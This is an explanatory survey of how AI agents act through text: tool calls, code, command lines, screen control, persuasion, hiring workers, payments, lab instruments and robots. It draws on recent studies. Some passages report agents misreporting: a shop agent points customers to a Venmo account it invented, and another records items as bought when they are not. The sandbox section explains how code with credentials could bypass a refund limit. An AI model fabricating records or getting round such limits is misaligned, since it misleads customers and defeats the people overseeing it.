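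The program also has an easily missed bug. It compares only the date, so a customer who bought a mug in the morning and came back for a second one in the evening gets an unwanted refund. With separate calls, the model might notice the different times, but the program refunds every such customer before the model runs again. The last row of the table is therefore usually the better choice, because it adds one turn in which the model or the owner can check the 30 pairs before any money moves. Chen and colleagues saw their agent learn a related habit during training. It cut its unnecessary batching of code blocks by a factor of about six, so it more often read one result before writing the next step.

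A crash can also lead to duplicate refunds. If the connection fails after the seventeenth refund and the model reruns the program, it will try to refund the same 17 orders again. Zhu and Cai note that some write operations are not safe to repeat. A careful shop would have its server reject a second refund for the same order.

Code also lets a model use APIs that nobody has written a tool for, provided the machine running the code has network access and the right credentials. The model can write its own tools as well, for instance by turning the duplicate check into a function with an adjustable time window. The code interpreter that OpenAI announced alongside its plugins in 2023 kept a session open throughout a conversation, so later code could use functions defined earlier. Some agents also save such functions for future tasks.

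### Does the format change the result?

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better when they act by writing code, an approach they called CodeAct. Each of 17 models expressed its actions as Python, as JSON (the notation of the tool calls above) and as text in a fixed format. When each action was a single tool call, so that loops and variables gave no advantage, Python did as well as the other formats or better for most models.

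The difference was larger on 82 tasks that typically required several calls to several tools. The models had at most ten turns and saw no worked examples. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with Python, and more than seven with the other formats.

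The gap of 20.7 points on 82 tasks amounts to 17 tasks, a large difference for a change of notation. But Wang and colleagues built the benchmark around problems that require combining tools, where code should help most, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary work benefits. Some models did better with JSON. Claude Instant solved 31.7% of the tasks with JSON and 20.7% with Python. Most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format. The researchers suspected that some closed models had been specially trained to make JSON calls. If so, the results partly reflect how familiar those models were with the format. Developers have since trained their models much more heavily on both tool calls and code, so the size of the 2024 gap can't be assumed to hold for current models.

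*SWE-agent* (2024) gave a model a special set of commands for moving around a software project, editing files and running tests, with feedback written for a model to read. Zhu and Cai report that, on the first attempt, the system fixed 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from GitHub projects. That score is long out of date, but the lasting finding is that redesigning the commands changed the results even with the same model.

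These older comparisons don't show whether notation matters when two interfaces offer exactly the same operations. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested this by comparing MCP with a command-line interface (CLI), which people and programs use to operate software with text commands. In a simulated house, for example, an agent could go to a desk by naming a tool and giving `desk 1` as its `destination` argument, or by typing a command such as `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`. Software translated both into the same internal action and executed it the same way. Only the descriptions, the required format and the wording of the feedback differed.

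Six models each attempted 334 tasks through both interfaces, which gave 2,004 pairs of runs. ALFWorld is the simulated house, WebShop is a simulated online shop and ScienceWorld sets simple science experiments. The scores are out of 100, with the CLI first:

| Model | ALFWorld (CLI / MCP) | WebShop (CLI / MCP) | ScienceWorld (CLI / MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
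| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Neither interface was consistently better, with the CLI scoring higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. The most striking difference was in ALFWorld, where Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with the CLI and 20.1 with MCP, but the same model did better with MCP in WebShop. Excluding that ALFWorld result, MCP's scores were on average half a point higher than the CLI's. Token use also varied. With MCP, Qwen3-14B used 54,900 more tokens per task in ALFWorld and 35,000 fewer in WebShop. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model on most of these tasks, the two interfaces' scores were never more than four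 points apart.

The two runs still diverged in 94.3% of the pairs, usually early and most often because the model chose a different action. In other cases, the model chose a sound action but wrote it incorrectly. In one MCP call, it put the destination next to the tool's name instead of inside the `arguments` field, and the software rejected the call. On the command line, the quoting rules removed the inch marks from a pillow size that a model was trying to select, so the command referred to a size that was not on the page.

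Shi and colleagues tried a repair procedure for such errors. After a failure, the model first settled on an action, then rewrote how it was expressed without reconsidering the choice. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only model they tested this way, improved by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. A good part of what looks like poor judgement in an agent may therefore be difficulty writing actions in the required notation, which a harness can help to fix.

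The study is less relevant to the usual argument over MCP and the command line, because its CLI accepted only the registered actions, one at a time, with no pipes, loops or files. This restriction was necessary to compare the notations fairly, but it removed the ability to combine commands, which is the main reason people prefer shells for agents. In the shop example, combining commands cut the job from 51 turns to two.

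### Restricting a tool and restricting a shell

A typed tool is easy to check. Every refund arrives as a named operation with an order number and a reason, so the shop's server can verify the caller, refuse anything above €50 and keep a readable log. But Zhu and Cai warn that individually permitted calls can add up to a result nobody would approve. Thirty refunds of €50 come to €1,500, for example, so the shop probably needs a daily limit too.

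A shell command can do almost anything the machine allows, so it is hard to judge from its text. A harness might block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but a line of Python can delete the same file without it. If the machine also holds the shop's payment credentials, a program can send a refund request straight to the payment company, bypassing the €50 limit in `refund_order`. Programs are also harder for a person to approve. The owner can easily judge a request to refund order A-0417, but to judge the program above, they would have to notice that it compares dates and ignores times.

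Developers therefore restrict where the code runs more than what it contains. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited files, network access and running time. In 2023, OpenAI gave its code interpreter no internet access. It acknowledged this made the tool less useful but called it the right initial trade-off. Connections to the outside world went through third-party plugins, which OpenAI described as the safety-first method. It also limited its browsing plugin to GET requests, the kind browsers use to fetch pages, which ruled out submitting forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. For instance, a GET request can still leak private data if the model puts the data in the web address.

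The two approaches can also be combined. A harness can run the model's program in a sandbox whose only route to the outside is a set of typed tools. The program can then loop over 2,000 orders in a single turn, but each refund still goes through `refund_order`, with its limit and log. AppWorld works much like this, with the agent writing Python that calls a fixed set of API functions. The drawback for the shop is that the program could only call services that someone had written a tool for.

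## Text commands compared with operating the screen

When nobody has written a tool for a program, an agent can still type commands that the program or the operating system already accepts, or it can work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus made for people. Researchers call an agent that uses screenshots, mouse and keyboard a computer-use agent. The model writes text in both cases, but commands and the GUI give it access to different parts of the software and return different information.

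The argument that text suffices for most digital actions needs only one of these routes to exist. Some developers make the stronger claim that commands alone would cover most tasks and agents could ignore the screen. Two studies from June 2026 tested this claim, one on phones and one on desktop computers.

### A phone without its screen

Android runs on Linux, and a developer can send shell commands to a phone from a computer through a program called the Android Debug Bridge. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, gave this connection to agents that received only terminal output, with no screenshots or descriptions of the screen. In one task, the agent had to delete a video from the Movies folder. It needed three commands, roughly these:

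```
ls /sdcard/Movies
rm /sdcard/Movies/backup_funny_zebra.mp4
ls /sdcard/Movies
```

The last command confirms that the file is gone. An agent using the screen took seven steps, including opening the Files app, finding its menu, entering the folder, searching for the video and confirming the deletion.

The tasks came from two existing test sets. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. The 117 tasks from MobileWorld take about twice as many steps and more often involve several apps. In both, a script checks the phone's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded.

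To find out how many of these tasks commands could do at all, Gu and colleagues looked for a working sequence of commands for each one. An AI agent that could study earlier attempts proposed solutions, with up to five tries per task, and a human reviewer commented on each try. A solution counted only if three outside professionals all agreed that it passed the script and didn't take the answer from the script's own code. This produced solutions for 103 of the AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the MobileWorld tasks (86.3%). The remaining 29 tasks fall into four groups:

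| What stopped the commands | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had to read or recognise a picture or video | 4 | 7 |
| The agent had to take a photo, video or sound recording | 4 | 1 |
| The agent had to draw | 2 | 0 |
| The control or information was only on the screen | 3 | 8 |

In the first group, the problem is mostly the agent's input. The agent can change the wallpaper with a command, but it can't tell which of four photos shows a sunflower. A harness that passed the image files to a model that accepts images would probably make most of these 11 tasks possible. One task asks for a tiger photo as a profile header, and the right file is named `tiger.jpg`. An agent could pass by reading the file name, but Gu and colleagues still counted the task as impossible for it.

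The last group is closer to a real limit on commands. For example, Google Maps showed the driving time between two cities in a panel, and a shopping app showed the total only in its cart. The researchers found no public API that returned either value.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 running in the Claude Code harness, completed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks (about 83) and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks (about 61). It failed about 20 AndroidWorld tasks and 40 MobileWorld tasks that could have been done with commands, compared with 13 and 16 that could not. More of its failures therefore came from the agent's own limits than from the limits of commands, especially on the longer tasks.

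Quotation marks and apostrophes caused some of the weaker agents' failures, and had also caused trouble in the earlier comparison of MCP with a command line. Gu and colleagues offered the agents four small tools that handled these characters. On AndroidWorld, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another, but no other model's rate changed by more than 1.4 points.

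### Was it the commands or the model?

Gu and colleagues present their results as a comparison of interfaces, but the models differed too. Their three screen agents used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them specially trained on phone tasks. The best scored 69.3% on AndroidWorld and 43.2% on MobileWorld. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, beat those scores by 2.5 and 8.7 points, but the study tested it only with text commands, so its leads could easily come from the model rather than the interface. Another screen agent has a published AndroidWorld score of 77.6%, higher than any command agent's, although its developers haven't released the code needed to reproduce it.

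A second experiment in the study gives better evidence for commands. The researchers had a model draft 45 tasks that are hard to do through a phone screen, such as deleting every file of one type or listing who sent a text during yesterday's meetings. The command agents completed between 60.7 and 68.9% of them, and the screen agents between 22.2 and 33.3%. Differences in model strength are unlikely to explain the gap. One command agent used MiniMax M2.7, which scored about 12 points below the best screen agent on AndroidWorld when it had only the shell. On the new tasks it scored 66.7%, twice as much as the same screen agent. Because the researchers picked tasks that favour commands, the result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

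The commands also relied on access that a person's phone would normally block. The agents worked on an emulator, a simulated phone. According to the instructions for MobileWorld, it was already "rooted", meaning that Android's usual barriers between apps were down. In both test sets, agents could write to an app's private database and restart the app to load the change. In MobileWorld, they could also query the databases behind the simulated online services and run commands on the servers. According to the instructions, administrative routes that needed no login were preferable to guessing passwords.

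No real shop gives a customer's assistant access to its database. The figures of 88.8 and 86.3% therefore show how much commands can do when permissions are not a limit. On an ordinary phone, both figures would presumably be lower, and MobileWorld's would fall more because so much of its data is stored on servers.

### Turning a desktop program into commands

An audio editor or a drawing program may have no text commands for most of what it does. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes a way to add them. The builder first finds out how the program works internally: which engine does the processing, how it stores projects, and which menu actions correspond to calls in a scripting interface. The builder then creates a command-line program whose commands use the application's own terms, such as adding a layer or trimming a clip. These commands return structured text, and the project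 stays in a file that an agent can inspect, with a history for undoing mistakes. To produce the final image or document, the command-line program runs the real application and checks that the output file exists. Each package can also include a skill file that explains its commands. The project's catalogue had 65 entries at the time of the report.

Blender, a program for making 3D scenes, suits this approach well because it already accepts Python scripts. An agent adds a cube with a command like this:

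```
cli-anything-blender --project scene.blend-cli.json object add cube --name Body
```

The command changes a text description of the scene. When the agent asks for a picture, the command-line program turns the description into a Python script, and Blender runs the script without opening a window. The program has 53 public commands for objects, materials, lights, cameras and animation.

The card game Slay the Spire II has no such scripting interface, so Yang and colleagues put a small program inside the running game. It reads the state of play and accepts actions through a web address on the same computer. An agent can play a card by naming it and its target, whereas an agent operating the screen would have to drag the card to the right place.

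This takes far more work than writing a definition for a calendar tool, and it doesn't always succeed. Yang and colleagues accept that agents may still need the screen if a program hides its state, offers no operations to connect to, can't run without a window, or produces results that appear only as pixels.

### The same 440 desktop tasks done both ways

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CLI-Anything's commands for a more closely matched comparison. It covered 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including Audacity, LibreOffice, Chrome and Zoom. Screen agents and command agents received the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts checked their results. The screen agents couldn't open a terminal. The command agents could look at anything, but could change files only through CLI-Anything's commands or application commands recommended in its skill files.

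The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. Three models worked both ways, and for them the gap was much larger:

| Model | Screen (%) | Commands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2 |

Results varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 with commands passed every task in the game-making program Godot, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5.4 on the screen. In 3D design, the figures were 67.3% and 46.9%. In graphics debugging, GPT-5.5 with commands passed only 9.8%, compared with 51.2% on the screen. One task asked for a four-page diagram of a software system, with named boxes and arrows. Every command agent completed it, and every screen agent failed. In the runs that the researchers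 describe, the screen agents ran out of steps partway through. The opposite happened when the task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. The screen agents used the label menu, but the available commands didn't reliably put labels into the saved project.

Speed favoured commands. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task with commands, and GPT-5.4 took about seven and a half on the screen.

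The checking scripts sometimes favoured agents that operated the screen. In one task, an agent had to add a sphere to a 3D drawing and change its label to "Planet". The command agent also gave the sphere the internal name "Planet", and failed because the script looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere". The instructions didn't mention the internal name, which the program fills in automatically when someone uses the menus.

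### What the figure of 69.3% means

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the commands caused most of the command agents' failures. They found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checking scripts tested. They then had GPT-5.5 add or repair commands until every condition was achievable, and reran the 440 tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

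The commands were revised with knowledge of the test tasks, so they were sure to cover those tasks, although the model still had to complete them itself. Someone building commands for real users doesn't know which tasks those users will bring, so the commands would have gaps again. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound on what filling the gaps could have gained this agent on these tasks. A better model or a less restricted command line could exceed that bound.

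When the researchers examined 80 of the original failures, they attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty commands. Yet when they supplied the commands and reran the tasks, the number of failures fell by only 41%, from about 228 to 135, so many tasks must have had a second problem. Results on spreadsheets and text documents got slightly worse, and results in the web browser stayed at 35.3%. Evidently, a model can have a command for each part of a task and still fail to find the right ones and combine them.

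In a similar test on the screen, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 of the tasks, naming the menus to open and the buttons to press. It finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. So ignorance of the procedure was not the main obstacle. The agent still had to find the right controls in the picture and keep track of a long series of actions.

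### Why a fixed set of commands is not a shell

In another failed task, an agent had to relabel four objects in a drawing made in the design program FreeCAD. CLI-Anything's program for FreeCAD tried to read the drawing as one of its own text-based project files and crashed. The agent found no other command for the job and declared the task infeasible, as its instructions required.

With an unrestricted shell, the agent could have tried changing the labels with a few lines of Python through FreeCAD's own scripting interface, but Zhou and colleagues had banned this. An agent that may run any code can bypass the application and edit the files directly, and the comparison then measures general programming skill. The ban was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the 48.2% weak evidence about the agents people actually use, which usually have a shell and often a screen as well.

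*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) compared three ways for a model to control desktop applications through text, using 368 tasks in eight applications. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, CLI-Anything's commands solved 17.4% of the tasks. When the same model wrote code using each application's software development kit (SDK), the programming interface provided by its developers, it solved 68.5%. The paper's own system, which generates commands automatically and checks that each one changes the saved file, solved 72.3%, and 74.5% once it could combine commands into larger ones for common goals.

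Wu and colleagues built a competing system, so they had a reason to want CLI-Anything to look bad. The 17.4% also isn't comparable with the 48.2% from the other study, because the tasks and models differ. The SDK result is harder to dismiss, because the SDKs already existed and using them worked almost four times as often as using commands built specially for agents. However, the generated commands used about 73% fewer tokens than the SDKs.

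The same study shows how much a model's apparent skill depends on the interface. The researchers gave the same model the same tasks and changed only the version of the application. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 33% of the tasks with version 3.10 of QGIS, a mapping program, and 65% with version 3.44. On one map, the agent had to construct 11 ranges of values by hand in the old version and failed after 33 turns. The newer version can create all the ranges from a single number, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns. In all 12 combinations of model and application, the model did better with the newest version than with the oldest, although developers had made the changes for human users.

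### How much business software has no API?

Developers of computer-use agents often justify them by pointing to software that has no API. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention industrial controls and older systems in finance and healthcare. They also write that an estimated 60 to 80% of enterprise workflows can be reached only through graphical interfaces, citing *Robotic Process Automation*, an editorial by van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018). The editorial introduces tools that operate other systems through their user interfaces, as a person would.

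Hu and colleagues' figure for workflows "behind" a graphical interface is weak evidence, because they don't say which companies or workflows were counted. It also measures something different from missing APIs. A clerk who types events into Google Calendar every morning is doing a workflow behind a graphical interface, even though Google Calendar has an API. A workflow can also have ten steps, nine of which have an API, and still need the screen for the tenth. And companies may automate a screen even when an API exists, because paying for access or getting approval from the IT department takes longer.

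Counting command lines instead of APIs causes similar confusion. Wu and colleagues write that most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line, and that existing ones often do little more than import and export files. But the applications in their tests had SDKs, which models used by writing code. The share of business software that text can't reach by any of these routes is unknown. The task counts from the phone study are better evidence than the 60 to 80% estimate, but they cover phone apps, not software such as a hospital's patient records system.

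### Screen agents have nearly caught up

The missing API also matters less than it used to. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write that only two years earlier, screen agents struggled to click precisely and did far worse than agents with APIs made for the task. They compared the two routes again with recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash, on two navigation tasks in simulated spaces and two tasks that involve marking objects in 3D scans or videos. The model, the inputs and the available operations were the same, and scores are out of 100:

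| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation from instructions | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigation by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Agents operating the screen scored higher than agents using text commands on two tasks and lower on two, never by more than four points. However, Aggarwal and Welleck built the screens themselves and included controls for exactly the operations the tasks needed. An agent using Audacity has to search through menus that contain hundreds of irrelevant commands. The experiment shows that agents lose little by clicking when the interface is clean, but it doesn't test how they fare with ordinary software.

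Aggarwal and Welleck cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 test by the company NeoCognition, in which they say the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. They also report that in their own earlier work, the advantage of having an API shrank with successive generations of Claude. These findings fit the desktop study, where three models did better using the screen than using an incomplete set of commands.

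Scores on OSWorld, a widely used test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, support the same conclusion. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% on 7 August 2026. Both worked from the screen alone, without a separate way to run code. The highest score for any system was 90.2%.

High scores on OSWorld are hard to interpret. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 10% of its tasks contain errors serious enough to make them invalid. Epoch AI also warns that differences between scores may come from skill with the terminal and Python, which agents can use to do some of the tasks. A harder version, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so one wrong cell in a long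 spreadsheet job could make the whole attempt fail.

An agent can use the screen to attempt much of what it cannot do with text commands. All 29 phone tasks that were impossible from the command line were possible on the screen, because they had been designed for it. An agent with both could at least attempt every task in the two sets. Whether it would succeed depends on its competence, and the June figures for that are already out of date because Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4.7. Google Maps, however, may well still show its driving times in the same panel.

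## Acting through people, payments, laboratories and robots

Commands and clicks change software directly, but some software is connected to things outside the computer. A program can pay a supplier, heat a chemical sample or send a message to someone who then acts on it. The model still only writes text, so people and machines have to carry out the actions, and someone has to arrange for them to be available.

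### Persuading people

A message can affect the world without any special equipment, because the person who reads it can act on the reason or request it contains. The sender needs a way to reach that person, and the person has to be willing to keep reading.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether a model's messages could persuade people to donate money. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gave 2,888 online participants a £1 bonus. After a text chat, each participant could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether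 they were talking to a person.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The likely reason is how fast a model can write. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI models wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

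The donation experiment's setting suited the AI. The canvassers had to type every message, with pasting disabled, and the experiment did not test how they would have done on a doorstep. The participants were also paid volunteers who stayed for a median of ten minutes, which few people would do for an unsolicited message. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

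### Hiring people

An agent can also pay someone to do physical work. The marketplace RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, has an API and an MCP server through which agents can search for, book and pay workers. The agent writes the task description, but it needs a funded account and a willing worker nearby.

There is little evidence that many agents have hired people this way. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through the API or MCP, which people can also use. The 303 tasks drew more than 50,000 applications, but only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded. Whoever posts a task can close it by hand, so "completed" doesn't show that anyone did the work. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required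 and sent a screenshot as proof, but the application was never accepted and the researcher was never paid.

Those figures cover only the site's first weeks. Rentahuman has since reported live use of its service, including data collection for AI and robotics companies and a laundromat managed by an AI, but this is the company's own account.

A shop in San Francisco provides firmer evidence that an agent can recruit staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the safety company Andon Labs took out a three-year lease and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a budget of $100,000 and a payment card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run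 vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. The shop has made sales but no profit.

Luna's mistakes are often about the physical world. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff explained the problem, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. The supplier had filled the order without trouble, much as a calendar service accepts a meeting on the wrong day. But working through people has one advantage over working through an API, because people can tell the agent when an instruction makes no sense.

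### How an agent pays

To make a payment, an agent only has to supply a payee, an amount and some proof of permission. The money has to be in somebody's account already, and the payment system has to accept the proof.

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a card, as Andon Labs did, but the seller can't tell from a valid card number whether the cardholder wanted that particular purchase. Stating a limit in the agent's instructions doesn't help the seller either, because the seller can't verify it. In an exchange from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one Claude agent offers another $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explains that its user has allowed it one purchase under $5.

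The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates instead of trusting the agent's claims. A digital signature lets others check that the holder of a secret key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for how they are paying. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

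Suppose a user wants a kettle for at most €40 and will be asleep when the agent finds one. The user first approves two open mandates, one describing the kettle and the other setting the budget and the card. The agent then finds a kettle for €34.50 and puts it in a basket. At checkout the mandates become closed, so they authorise only a payment of €34.50 for that basket. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that either the user or the agent can give this final authorisation. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that version 0.2, which Google released on 28 April 2026, added support for purchases with no person present.

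If the user later disputes the charge, the mandates are evidence of what they agreed to. They would help a user whose agent had spent €55. Because the protocol deals with the agent's authority rather than its competence at choosing a kettle, the mandates would help much less if a €34.50 kettle had the wrong plug, unless the open mandate had mentioned plugs.

Few people seem to be buying things this way yet. On 28 July 2026, *AP2*, a page from the website-scanning software company Lumar, listed adoption as "early pilots", with a flat trend.

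### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing whether a model could handle a business's money, using a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop, which consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. When it needed physical help, it emailed Andon Labs, whose employees stocked the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, because the email tool couldn't reach real ones.

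The shop lost money. Claudius could find suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, but when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to people who argued for them. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo. At one point it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

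Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a shop that did better business than in the first. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, could look up what each item had cost, check prices in a web browser and create links to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

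Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, which may be why they shared many weaknesses. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the phase, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from each.

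Even then, Claudius could not buy anything by itself, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person first. People also kept it out of legal trouble. An employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

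Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could do much better at running the vending machine. Petersson has an obvious interest in that conclusion. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, another of the company's shopping agents lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the journalists' conference.

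### Running laboratory instruments

Many laboratory instruments already take instructions from a computer. A liquid-handling robot, for example, moves tiny measured amounts of liquid between wells in a plastic plate. A program might tell it to move 50 microlitres from one well to another with a line like this (invented):

```python
pipette.transfer(50, plate["A1"], plate["B1"])
```

A model can write a line of instructions for a laboratory robot, and the instrument's own software turns that line into motor movements. But the laboratory must have the robot, the right chemicals in the right wells and a clean plate in the right slot.

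Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this method in 2023 for Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4. The model could search the web, consult an instrument's documentation, run Python and start an experiment. It planned two well-known types of chemical reaction that join carbon atoms, calculated the volumes and wrote code for a liquid handler and a heating device. When it got a command for the heating device wrong, it looked up the documentation and corrected the code. People still moved the plates between machines. Zhu and Cai treat experiments like this as good evidence that a model can control a particular apparatus in this way. The experiments are much weaker evidence about long unattended operation, rare hazards or other instruments.

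Connecting the instruments is often the slow part, because each maker has its own programming interface. Anthropic released a preview of a common interface, the Model Hardware Standard, on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*). According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, setting up a laboratory's hardware typically takes weeks or months, and the standard reduces the integration work to hours or minutes.

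The standard adds a driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver provides simple commands for the device, such as reading a temperature or setting one. It also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. Users can add facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. The agent sends its commands through a command line, MCP or a program it has written. Because the driver enforces the safety limits, they should hold no matter what the model writes, like the €50 cap in the code behind `refund_order`.

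Most of the early users whose results Anthropic published were research laboratories. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent used instruments attached to three computers with incompatible interfaces to run experiments on the effects of different drug doses, about three times faster than before. At the University of Washington, an agent watched a machine copy DNA and stopped it at the right moment. Genentech, a biotechnology company, automated a standard protein test as a proof of concept. Its researchers had to steer Claude towards recognising that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused some errors.

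QuEra, which builds quantum computers, needs its lasers to stay at a very precise frequency. A controller developed by an agent restored that frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. This figure measures the finished program's performance, not a model's decisions while the laser drifted. Anthropic saw the same division of labour when Claude aligned a laser. Claude adjusted the beam, checked the effect through a camera and repeated this until it understood the response, then wrote a script that did the alignment in one command. Models play fast browser games the same way, by writing programs to get around their slow responses.

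All of these results come from partners that Anthropic selected for a product launch. They show that the arrangement can work in well-equipped laboratories, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. The standard also requires a device with a programming interface. Many ordinary machines lack one, including coffee makers, as Petersson noted about his café.

### Moving robots

To control a robot arm, a model has to specify a continuing series of movements. It can write these as text too, for instance as a row of numbers for how far each joint should turn, and software passes the numbers to the motors. The model also needs camera images from the robot to track where the arm has ended up.

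Most models built for robots use an extra component, called an action head, to produce continuous movements directly rather than writing them as text, since text tokens seem too coarse for fine motion. Earlier systems such as RT-2 expressed robot actions as tokens. In a November 2026 paper, Aggarwal and Welleck compared the two approaches by training two models on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks in which a pair of simulated arms handled a gift box. One model was π0.5, a specialised robot model from Physical Intelligence. The other was Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, which takes in images and text and writes text.

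The ordinary model succeeded in 56% of attempts on 1,000 new instances, and π0.5 in 59%. With that many attempts, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. Writing movements as text therefore reduced success little or not at all on these tasks, though both models still failed more than 40% of the time.

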